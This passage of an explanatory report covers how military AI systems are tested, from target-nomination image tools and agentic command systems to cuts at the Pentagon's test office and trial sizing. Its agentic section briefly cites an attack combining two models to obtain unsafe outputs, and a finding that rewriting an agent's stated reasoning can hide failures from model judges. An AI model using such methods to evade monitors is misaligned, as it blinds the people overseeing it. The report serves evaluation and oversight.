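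| Measure | How testers can obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | Count the nominations that the pair handles correctly, then compare the tool alone and operators alone | It weighs a lost target the same as a strike on a bus |
| Catch rate | Plant known errors at a realistic frequency | Operators can raise it by rejecting almost everything |
| Workload | Record the backlog and skipped checks, and ask operators to rate their effort | Operators may feel comfortable because they have stopped checking |
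| Calibrated trust | Compare how often operators accept nominations with how often the tool is right, in each condition | The two rates can match while operators accept the wrong nominations |
| Time to intervene | Time the interval from the first sign of a fault until the system stops | Fresh volunteers react faster than a crew in its sixth hour |

Joint accuracy, the most tempting of these measures to report alone, can mislead because it counts all errors equally. If 60 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and operators catch 60% of the errors but reject 10% of the valid nominations, they handle 36 + 846 = 882 correctly, or 88%. Accepting every nomination would have scored 94%. The operators therefore lower joint accuracy, even though they cut the number of wrong nominations that get through from 60 to 24. If attacking a bus is much worse than losing a target, the system is better with the operators,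 despite the lower score.

Testers need to compare operators' trust in the tool with its accuracy separately for each condition. Suppose the tool is right 94% of the time in summer and operators accept 93% of its nominations. In snow it is right 70% of the time, but they still accept 91%. Over the whole year their trust may look only slightly too high, but in snow their acceptance rate is 21 percentage points above the tool's accuracy. A questionnaire asking operators whether they trust the tool would probably not reveal this gap.

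Testers measuring the time to intervene should run the clock until the system has stopped. In the earlier missile example, a tester who stopped the clock when the supervisor pressed the button would leave out the two seconds the system takes to respond.

### What the Pentagon's test guidance requires

The test office's manual includes many of these measures in some form. The Department of Defense requires testers to examine whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. Testers must also examine whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. The manual covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, so it would apply to the image tool even without a weapon attached, provided the programme buys it through the defence acquisition system.

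The manual is weaker on the operator's limits. It defines workload as how much work the system can handle, and response time as how quickly the system reacts to the user. A tool could do well on both measures while its operators fell behind. Elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, so a test team has grounds to measure the strain on them. The manual sets no minimum catch rate or number of trials.

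The manual's requirements for updates are fairly specific. Programme managers must write down what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must support timely detection of data drift, automatic alerts or shutdowns, and a way to return to an earlier version. Lugo and Davis found much less in the software pathway, where direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance was weak or missing. A programme office that reads only the pathway's instruction could easily overlook the manual's stricter duties.

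Several guidebooks add practical detail. The Department of Defense issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), about tests during development, and a companion on autonomous systems (2025). Instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Test guidance is generally not binding, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, so a manager who is short of time may ignore a guidebook.

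The manual appears to remain in force, although the department has been cutting test requirements. In a November 2025 memorandum, the defence secretary ordered officials to reduce test oversight and streamline the rules. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual in July 2026 and recorded no change to it. A department instruction on testing cyber capabilities, issued the same month, still requires testers to follow the manual's parent instruction. The manual's status since then is less certain, because the standard test methods that President Trump's June memorandum called for were due in early October.

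Programmes may not follow a rule even when it is in force. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published that October. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner's (2026) account of the audit, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those guidelines are broader than the test manual, so this does not establish how many programmes skipped a required test.

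The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the image tool does. Its largest gap is that it expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Programmes that use language models therefore have no equivalent operational test manual, even though the January 2026 strategy sets a goal of putting the newest commercial models into service within a month.

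### When a system plans and acts over many steps

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. An agent is a model with tools, memory and a control program that lets it divide a goal into steps and carry them out. The department promised to test Agent Network rigorously. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods are adequate for testing such systems rigorously in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists.

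They found that established tests rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers normally assume that they can group similar cases and try one from each group. Suppose an agent proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to another support area, and the other takes away the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might sample the harmless one and approve the group.

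A tester can judge each of the image tool's nominations separately, but each step an agent takes uses the results of the one before. An agent might search for a vehicle, choose which radar to consult, summarise the results and draft a strike plan. The plan can look sensible even if the agent misread the radar. If each of 20 steps went right 99% of the time and errors were independent, the whole sequence would go right only 82% of the time. Because the steps depend on one another, the real rate can't be calculated this way, and a tester has to run complete sequences repeatedly to measure it.

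The 3/n rule is hard to apply to an agent with memory. Suppose an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships, mixing its own guesses with real sightings, and passes it from one watch to the next. This memory makes the agent behave differently from the one that passed the test, so the test evidence is no longer valid even though nobody has changed the software. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid, but the next watch would lose the continuity that made the agent useful.

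Agents that pass tests separately can also fail when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, compared with under 3% of the time using either one alone. Although the experiment involved a deliberate attacker rather than a military planning system, it gives testers a reason to attack the assembled system and to retest it whenever someone adds an agent.

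Richard and colleagues propose replacing the broad claim that a system is safe with ten narrower ones that testers can check. For an agent that drafts strike plans, the main methods would work roughly as follows:

- Commanders define the missions and conditions in which they will trust the agent, and testers sample from that range.
- Testers inspect the whole path to an answer, including the sources the agent chose and the order of its actions.
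- Separate software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules and blocks violations before they happen.
- Testers run the same task many times from the same starting state to learn how much the results normally vary.
- Engineers change single items in the agent's memory, or insert known faults between agents, and trace the effects.
- The programme keeps a frozen copy of the approved agent and gives both versions the same live tasks to see whether they have drifted apart.

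The blocking rules look the most promising for weapons, since an engineer can write a precise rule that no order may leave the system without an officer's authorisation. A rule against misunderstanding a commander's intent is much harder to write. When circumstances change, an agent that sensibly reorders its priorities can look the same from outside as one that has drifted from its goal.

Reading thousands of long action records would exhaust human testers, so programmes may want another model to judge the records. Richard and colleagues advise using model judges to explore and sort cases, but not to certify a system. In one study they cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence the stated reasoning might hide a failure from the judge.

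Some evidence about an agent can be gathered only once it is in service, so officials must keep renewing the decision to field it. They would set an expiry condition for each piece of evidence and name someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. For instance, approval might lapse after 30 days, or as soon as the agent gained access to a new database.

The proposals have not been tried in command and control, and many of the methods come from preprints or other industries. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work, without testing a military one. Classified programmes may already have solved some of them. They also leave human supervision largely unassessed because, they argue, testers can't judge whether an operator trusts an agent appropriately until they have measured how reliably the agent behaves. Operator trials with agents therefore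 depend on solving the variation problem first. Until then, a commander who approves an agent's plans has even less evidence to rely on than the image tool's operator has.

### Testing, delay and late discovery

Weapons programmes often blame problems found in testing for their delays. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", because programmes often start with unrealistic plans and optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform. The schedule slips when a test exposes a fault that was already there. In June 2025 GAO put the average expected time to deliver a first capability at about 12 years for 79 major programmes, up from ten years for 82 programmes in 2019. Those averages don't show how much of the time was spent on testing.

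Patriot's software misclassified aircraft in operational tests before the 2003 war, but the army avoided the work of changing operator training to cover the fault. Patriot units then shot down two friendly aircraft. More testing alone would not have helped, since the testers had already seen the problem. The US Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, which in Hawley's view effectively removed the weapon from combat.

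Testing can also be needlessly slow. CNAS argues that the department should revise its test safety rules for uncrewed systems, because a failure does not endanger a crew. GAO wants testers involved from the start and tests run in repeated short rounds. It found that Pentagon policy largely lacked these practices for the two acquisition pathways that account for most weapons spending, but included more of them for the software and urgent pathways. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

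Delaying a better version means that more wrong nominations get through review. Suppose 42 per 1,000 get through with the old image tool and 24 with the new one. At 600 nominations a day, each week of waiting adds about 76 wrong nominations. Suppose also that the new version has a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault, which would raise the figure to 200 per 1,000 and which the unit would take a month to notice. Compared with keeping the old tool, that risk adds an expected 284 wrong nominations. The new version is better only in the other nine cases out of ten, so each week of waiting adds an expected 68. A test that was sure to find the fault would therefore justify up to four weeks of delay.

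The answer depends on the invented figures, and a manager could reverse it by assuming a smaller fault or a more alert unit. Fielding the new version in stages avoids part of the choice. The unit could use it in summer desert, where testers have evidence, and keep the old version for snow until the winter trial is finished. The software must then let commanders run both versions and set separate limits for each, and engineers have to build in that ability well before the test begins.

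## Independent review of programmes and the people to do it

If a manager can reverse a testing decision by changing a few assumptions, someone else needs to check those assumptions, and the programme's own testers are badly placed to do so. Suppose the image tool's test team works for a manager who has promised the tool by September. In the trial, operators catch 66 of 100 planted errors, three short of the required 69. The team reviews the 34 misses and decides that five of the images were too blurred to be fair. Excluding them raises the result to 66 out of 95, or 69.5%, which looks like a pass. Nobody has lied, and the five images may have been too blurred, but the team had no reason to check whether any of the 66 errors that operators caught were in unfairly easy images.

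Each US armed service also has its own test organisation, but it belongs to the service that wants the weapon. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's testers had the clout to get faults fixed (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

Outside reviewers have their own bias. They may ask for more tests than a programme needs, because Congress may blame them for missing a fault but seldom blames them when a weapon arrives late. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the magazine that the Pentagon test office adds value but is "burdensome".

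### What the Pentagon test office can do

Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat who opposes the recent cuts, traces the decision to scandals over weak testing, including those involving M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing as well in 1986, after army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

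The office's main powers are in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take concerns to the defence secretary without anyone's permission. These powers are statutory, so the board that can waive non-statutory requirements cannot remove them, but it might be able to waive the office's manual on testing AI.

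A reviewer first needs access to data. The director can see any defence department record that the job requires, including the data behind simulations, and can send observers to watch testers prepare and run operational tests. A reviewer with the same access to the image tool's trial could examine all 100 planted errors and ask why the team dropped five.

Reviewers can do more before a trial than after it, because they can still insist that the plan include, for example, testing in snow. Under an early version of the law, a major programme could not begin operational tests until the director had approved the plans in writing, including the funding. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, said that a programme's master test plan goes through many drafts so that nothing important is missing.

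The director reports to Congress by 31 January each year. The report must assess any waivers of testing requirements and departures from test plans, so the legislators who vote on a programme's budget could learn that it had dropped its winter trial. The services can comment on the report but cannot delay it.

In the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, Congress also barred major programmes from going beyond low-rate production before initial operational testing. This limit works well for missiles, which are produced over several years. It would give a reviewer much less power over the image tool, because a programme can copy software to every unit in an afternoon.

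Independent review also fails if the findings do not reach the people who need them. The Patriot test findings never reached the people who train operators. The law requires the director to pass safety concerns to the programme manager, but does not mention those trainers.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days. Warren's letter puts the budget cut at almost 80%.

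Some posts later came back. GAO published these figures for authorised civilian posts, to which the last row adds totals:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
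| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The units in the table add up to 89 posts in May 2025, not 126, so the table evidently leaves some out. The missing posts may have belonged to the two directorates that the office closed. Ten of the 15 posts that returned went to space and cyber, while the land unit, which had been the largest, regained one.

### What GAO found

Between January and June 2026, GAO audited the reorganisation at the request of a Senate committee. Auditors compared the office's structure and staffing before and after the order and interviewed officials in the office and elsewhere in the department. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit research centre that supplied the office with analysts and managed its test data.

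The office oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes a year from 2021 to 2024. The number then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop of 92, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others, and it is unclear how far the staff shortage influenced those decisions.

The number of programmes per authorised civilian post, a rough measure of workload, rose from 2.1 before the cuts to 5.8 when staffing was lowest, and was 3.8 in January 2026. If the office had kept all 265 programmes, the January figure would have been 5.9. These ratios count administrators and omit military staff, so they do not describe any one person's job, but the January figure clearly understates the strain because the office had dropped programmes.

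Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare. They also lost access to the institute's test data for about two months when the contract ended, just as they were taking over work from colleagues who had left. They had fewer secure rooms for reading classified material.

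The office also lost its deputy directors from the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career civil servants. They had roughly the standing of a two-star general, and less senior staff added the deputies' duties to their own. Rank mattered because a junior official can spot the five missing images as easily as a senior one, but will find it harder to make a general rerun the trial.

Coverage was thinnest among programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding prototypes and new equipment quickly. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes (about 14%), according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.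 The law does not explicitly place these programmes under the office's oversight, so coverage might have been low even without the cuts.

The staffing figures are solid, but the evidence of harm is weaker. It comes largely from action officers, who know the work best but have a reason to defend their office. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any weapon had reached troops with an undetected fault. That is limited reassurance only a year after the cuts, because a smaller office is less likely to find such faults, and some appear only in combat. Comparing how many serious faults reviewers found per programme before and after May 2025 would be more informative.

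### The department's reasons

Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to its statutory role and place more trust in the services. Some people who value the office offer some support for this. Kendall said its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make sense. Zacharias acknowledged that it did work the law did not list, such as promoting new test methods, though he thought the services lacked the staff to take that over.

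However, an independent review is meant to duplicate part of the programme's own work, as a second signature on a cheque does. The useful distinction is between repeating a check and providing something nobody else has. The two months without access to the institute's data showed that nobody else could provide it. By that measure, the order cut posts too quickly, even if a slower review would have found some to remove.

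In November 2025 Hegseth argued for speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A late weapon leaves troops with an older, possibly worse one. But if the added acquisition risk is a fault missed for lack of testing, troops will discover it, and operational risk will increase. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. The department has not published a comparison of delivery times and later faults, which it would need to show that the reorganisation also got better weapons to units sooner.

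Involving testers earlier, as GAO recommends, is another way to save time, but according to Warren's letter, the department had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. Early involvement also requires enough staff, because a reviewer with four programmes has less time to attend design meetings than one with two.

The estimated saving of $300 million a year is plausible as a cut in spending. The office had about $389 million for fiscal 2025, according to federal data, much of it for contractors. But the estimate does not include the cost of faults that go undetected. The saving is 0.02% of the department's proposed $1.5 trillion budget for 2027, and one large refit could cost as much as the cut saves in a year. The old office would not necessarily have prevented every refit, though. The KC-46 tanker's faulty camera system, which needed a substantial redesign, dates from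 when the office was at full strength.

Congress had asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, and the report was overdue in May 2026. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth which studies had informed the order and who had calculated the $300 million figure.

### Which findings concern AI

Almost all of this evidence concerns weapons in general. GAO's summary of the audit names no AI programme, and its tables do not separate AI from other technology. It is therefore unknown how many of the 92 programmes that left the list used AI, or how many of the 15 rapid-fielding efforts still on it use AI.

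One of the closed directorates handled emerging technologies as well as policy and strategic initiatives, although its staff or duties may have moved elsewhere. LaPlante gave his informed opinion that the need for expert testers would grow as weapons used more AI and complex software.

The cuts are still likely to matter more for AI, because a missile may keep the same design for years, while a programme can retrain a model every month. If a reviewer needs 40 hours to check the evidence for one version of the image tool, 12 versions a year take 480 hours, more than a quarter of one person's working time. With 3.8 programmes per post, the reviewer would have little time for the others.

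The office might not review the image tool at all, because its legal duties centre on major programmes. That category is based mainly on cost, and software can be cheap. The director can designate a smaller programme as major, but has less reason to do so when the office is short-staffed. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of rapid-fielding and other smaller programmes. Such a rule could cover the image tool, but the office would need more staff to review it properly.

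The office may try to fill the gap with AI. Warren and Norcross asked how the office would measure its performance if automation took over some staff duties. Software could help by searching thousands of test records for missing trials, but Richard and colleagues' advice against letting a model certify another system would also apply here.

### Public reports and the 2027 defence bill

On 30 July 2026 the department removed links to 25 years of the office's annual reports. According to Defense News, an official explained that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, because an AI system can combine small disclosures from hundreds of pages, but it applies better to future reports than to old ones that anyone could already have copied. In mid-August anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the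 department's website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that reposted them. By the end of the month, readers needed a department identity card to open them there.

The law requires a version of the report for Congress that is unclassified and free of distribution controls. Programme managers elsewhere can learn from a published account of a failed test, and a manager who expects publication has a reason to fix the fault before the report comes out. Restricting the report to officials loses much of this benefit.

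Section 904 of the 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, along with funds for outside research centres. The 2027 request was the first made under that law. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the budget tables for research and testing, came out in April, but whether the request meets the new standard has not been established. Warren and Norcross argued in August that the audit showed a continuing breach.

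The compromise defence bill of December 2026, which was not yet law on 8 December, has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The part on deputies follows the June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The June text would require enough deputies to supervise the office, all from the Senior Executive Service, which would restore the rank that the reorganisation removed. It sets no minimum number of action officers to work under them. Negotiators added annual reports to the June heading after the department took the reports offline, probably in response, but the new heading does not specify whether the public or only Congress would have access.

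Another section would create a "test and evaluation repository". In the June House text, this is a directory of test facilities, with their equipment and booking contacts, rather than a store of test results. The House Armed Services Committee describes a similar provision in the same way. The image tool's manager could use the directory to find a snowy test range, but not to look up how another recognition model had performed there. If the compromise keeps that version, it will not address GAO's concern that the test office depends on a contractor for its data.

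The bill would also change an alternative test pathway for designated programmes, under a heading that first appeared in the U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026). Such a pathway could bring in the early, repeated testing that GAO recommends, or let programmes skip independent checks. For an AI programme, which of these happens would depend largely on whether the test office still approves the plan and sees the raw results after each retraining.

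## Measuring whether a programme achieved its purpose

A reviewer with every raw test result can tell whether a system met its specification, but not whether the specification was worth meeting. To find out whether a programme achieved its purpose, evaluators can count four kinds of thing.

| What evaluators count | Examples for the image tool | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Versions delivered, units equipped, people with accounts | Whether anyone uses the tool well |
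| Speed | Minutes from satellite pass to the commander's decision | Whether the decision was right |
| Decision quality | Wrong nominations accepted and valid ones rejected, per 1,000 | What happened on the ground afterwards |
| Results in operations | Enemy vehicles destroyed, own losses, civilians harmed | How much of the result the tool caused |

Activity and speed are the easiest to measure because software logs them automatically. Wrong decisions are harder to count because someone has to find out what a sample of vehicles really were, and civilian harm can take months to establish.

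The metrics the Pentagon adopted in 2026 mostly measure activity and speed. Under the January strategy, officials must report deployment velocity and operational cycle time every month for the department's priority AI projects, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The summary lists no metric for civilian harm. Under another rule, quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI have their funding reviewed. This gives exercise planners a reason to include AI even where it does not help.

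Suppose the image tool's manager delivers a new version in 25 days, doubles the number of operators using it, and cuts the time from image to decision from 20 minutes to five. All three figures would look good in a monthly report. But if the unit now handles 1,200 nominations a day instead of 600, and hurried operators let through 42 wrong ones per 1,000 instead of 24, then about 50 wrong nominations reach the commander each day, up from about 14.

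A tool can also improve decisions while making results worse. If it halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets a force strike ten times as often, wrongful strikes rise fivefold. The force also hits at least ten times as many valid targets, so a commander might still count the tool as a success. Evaluators should therefore publish totals as well as rates.

In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The missile hit the school in Minab on the same day. It is unclear whether the school is among those targets, but hitting a school adds as much to a count of targets struck as hitting a barracks.

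User counts have similar limits. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that figure in September 2026, citing a Pentagon official. Such counts are useful early on, because a tool that nobody opens cannot improve any decision. Even then, the number of aircraft equipped with a tool is a poor guide to how many pilots use it. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, published by The War Zone, reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once put AI assistants in fighter cockpits, and at least one pilot switched his off before it could help because he thought it would endanger him.

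### Crews with and without AI

The US Air Force has run some of the few public comparisons of military staff with and without AI, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, companies and an Air Force coding team write software for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Battle managers from the United States, and in some events from Canada and Britain, then try the software in Las Vegas on simulated problems.

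| Event in 2025 | Task | Crews without AI | Software, or crews using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July | Match a weapon to a target | 16 minutes, three options | About eight seconds, ten options |
| DASH 3, September | Plan a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

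Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that crews in the first event worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Because crews used the software second, practice may account for some of the gain. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

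The project's leader said the software's errors in that event were "on par with human error". If the number of answers triples and the error rate stays the same, somebody has to find three times as many wrong answers.

The second event made that problem much larger. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A crew would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and at that rate 1,800 of 6,000 would be invalid. Henley reports that a single adjustment would have raised that share above 90%, but gives no result from a rerun.

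Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who supplied the table's figures for the second event, told The War Zone that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The software might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when cloud would block the sensor's view. The eight seconds do not include the time a person needs to spot such problems.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a wide gap in the third event, 97% against 48%, but does not state the number of plans behind the percentages, the scoring rules, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). It had the expertise to do so, but it was also running the project that the experiment was meant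 to advance.

The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, luck alone would raise the highest score to nearly 90% on average. Luck could hardly explain a 49-point lead over the crews, but the winning tool would probably score lower in a second trial.

The setting put the crews at a further disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated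 the written guidance so that its software could read them. Crews would probably score above 48% on familiar work, and the tool would probably score below 97% on data the company had not prepared.

The third event could not properly test the kind of mistake Claude had described, because organisers added weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Planning a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

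The 97% describes plans that the software produced, but the Air Force intends people to choose among them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person working with AI often does worse than the better of the two alone, so a good score for the software doesn't show that the team will do well. The Air Force had planned to measure missed decision opportunities and the operator's confidence alongside speed and errors, according to its notice to companies for the event on courses of action, reposted by BidNet Direct. Henley's account of the third event gives no figure for missed opportunities or confidence, only an officer's remark that her trust had grown.

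Later events have added little evidence on quality. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the earlier events and asked operators to act as "expert evaluators" while developers sat behind them and changed the software in response. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) reports one captain's claim that his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. After a week of practice the team would have been faster with its old tools too, and people who helped shape a product are not neutral judges of it. The next event compared runs with and without the companies' software and scored them in real time, but Henley's article on it, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no scores.

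DASH is therefore good evidence that software can draft options much faster than people, but weaker evidence that crews make better decisions. It was not designed to measure results in operations.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim about staff savings comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), written for a Georgetown University research centre, describes this work. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, which summarises Probasco's findings, reports that the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputedly the most efficient in US military history. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, says the corps needed 20 soldiers.

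Maven plausibly saves a lot of labour. Without it, staff collected data, requested permission and matched munitions to targets largely by hand. Software can pass a request along without a person retyping it. Much of this work involves no judgement about the target, so automating it doesn't necessarily make decisions worse.

Whether the saving was a hundredfold depends on who is counted. Suppose the 2,000 included everyone who gathered and interpreted intelligence for the Iraq cell, while the 20 were only the soldiers at Maven screens. If another 180 people supported those soldiers, from imagery analysts to the companies' engineers, the true saving would be tenfold, because those 180 would still need pay, training and secure offices.

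The two cells also worked in different conditions. The Iraq cell faced a live enemy, and its mistakes killed people. About two decades later, the corps was running an exercise with better sensors and networks, which would have helped it even without Maven. The corps had also helped to develop the system it was assessing.

Efficiency means output per person, so a cell could match the Iraq cell's efficiency while choosing more wrong targets. The ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people could give each decision a combined 72 seconds of working time, compared with two hours for 2,000 people. Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on how much of the two hours went on paperwork. To find out, evaluators would have to give similar units the same targets with and without Maven, count everyone who supports each unit, and have someone outside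 the corps check the units' choices.

### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose evaluators want to know whether the redesigned image tool reduces wrong decisions from 10% to 6%. A wrong decision means accepting a civilian vehicle or rejecting a military one. The evaluators randomly assign nominations to operators using the old version or the new one, then compare the decisions with answers that neither group has seen.

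They first choose how often they are willing to be misled. Testing at the 5% level means that if the two versions are equally good, the trial has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference anyway. A power of 80% means that if the improvement is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The corresponding points on the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of decisions needed in each group is:

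n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With error rates of 10% and 6%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.1464 / 0.0016, or about 720 decisions. Evaluators would expect about 72 wrong decisions in the first group and 43 in the second.

With only 100 decisions in each group, the trial would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the same improvement. A manager could report "no significant difference" between two versions that differ a great deal. Detecting smaller improvements, or reductions in rare errors, requires much larger trials. A fall from 10% to 8% needs about 3,200 decisions per group, and a fall from 1% to 0.6% needs about 7,800.

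The figure of 720 is correct only if every decision is independent. People in the same crew share training, habits and a supervisor, so their decisions resemble one another. Evaluators can correct for this in the same way as for images from the same flight. If the correlation within a crew is 0.05 and each crew makes 30 decisions, the trial has to be 2.45 times as large. Each group then needs about 1,760 decisions, or 59 crews.

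Having each crew make more decisions reduces the number of crews needed, but never below 36 per group. At 120 decisions per crew, each group still needs 42 crews, so an armed force with ten trained crews cannot run this trial.

A trial could have every crew use both the old and new versions of a system, in random order. Comparing each crew with itself removes much of the effect of differences in crew skill and can greatly reduce the number of crews needed. But habits can carry over from one version to the other. Operators who learn from the new version to check the age of a site's file may keep doing so when they use the old one, which would make the new version look less useful than it is.

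### The cost of each error avoided

A significant result does not tell a manager whether the improvement was worth its price. The simplest calculation divides the extra cost by the number of errors it prevents:

cost per error avoided = (cost with the change − cost without it) / (errors without the change − errors with it)

Suppose the redesign costs $2 million and stays useful for a year, during which the tool makes 219,000 nominations. Cutting the rate of wrong decisions by four percentage points would prevent 8,760 wrong decisions, at about $230 each. The total cost should include retraining operators and repeating the tests, minus any money the change saves.

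The estimate of $230 per error avoided is imprecise, even though the trial was large enough to show that the new version is better. With 720 independent decisions in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the four-point difference runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points, so the cost per error avoided could be anywhere from about $130 to $760.

Managers also need to compare changes in the order they would make them, because an earlier change can leave fewer errors for a later one to prevent. Suppose extra reviewers would cost $526,000 a year and reduce wrong decisions from 10% to 8%, at a cost of $120 per error avoided. If the programme hires them first and the redesign then removes two-fifths of the remaining errors, the redesign prevents about 7,000 errors instead of 8,760, and its cost per error avoided rises to $285.

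Evaluators should calculate the cost of avoiding each kind of error separately, because $230 may be too much to pay to avoid rejecting a valid supply truck but very little to pay to prevent an attack on an ambulance. They can list what each option costs and which harms it prevents, without putting a price on a human life, and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

### When no trial is possible

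In wartime, commanders may refuse to withhold a promising tool from half their units, and evaluators then have to learn what they can from ordinary use.

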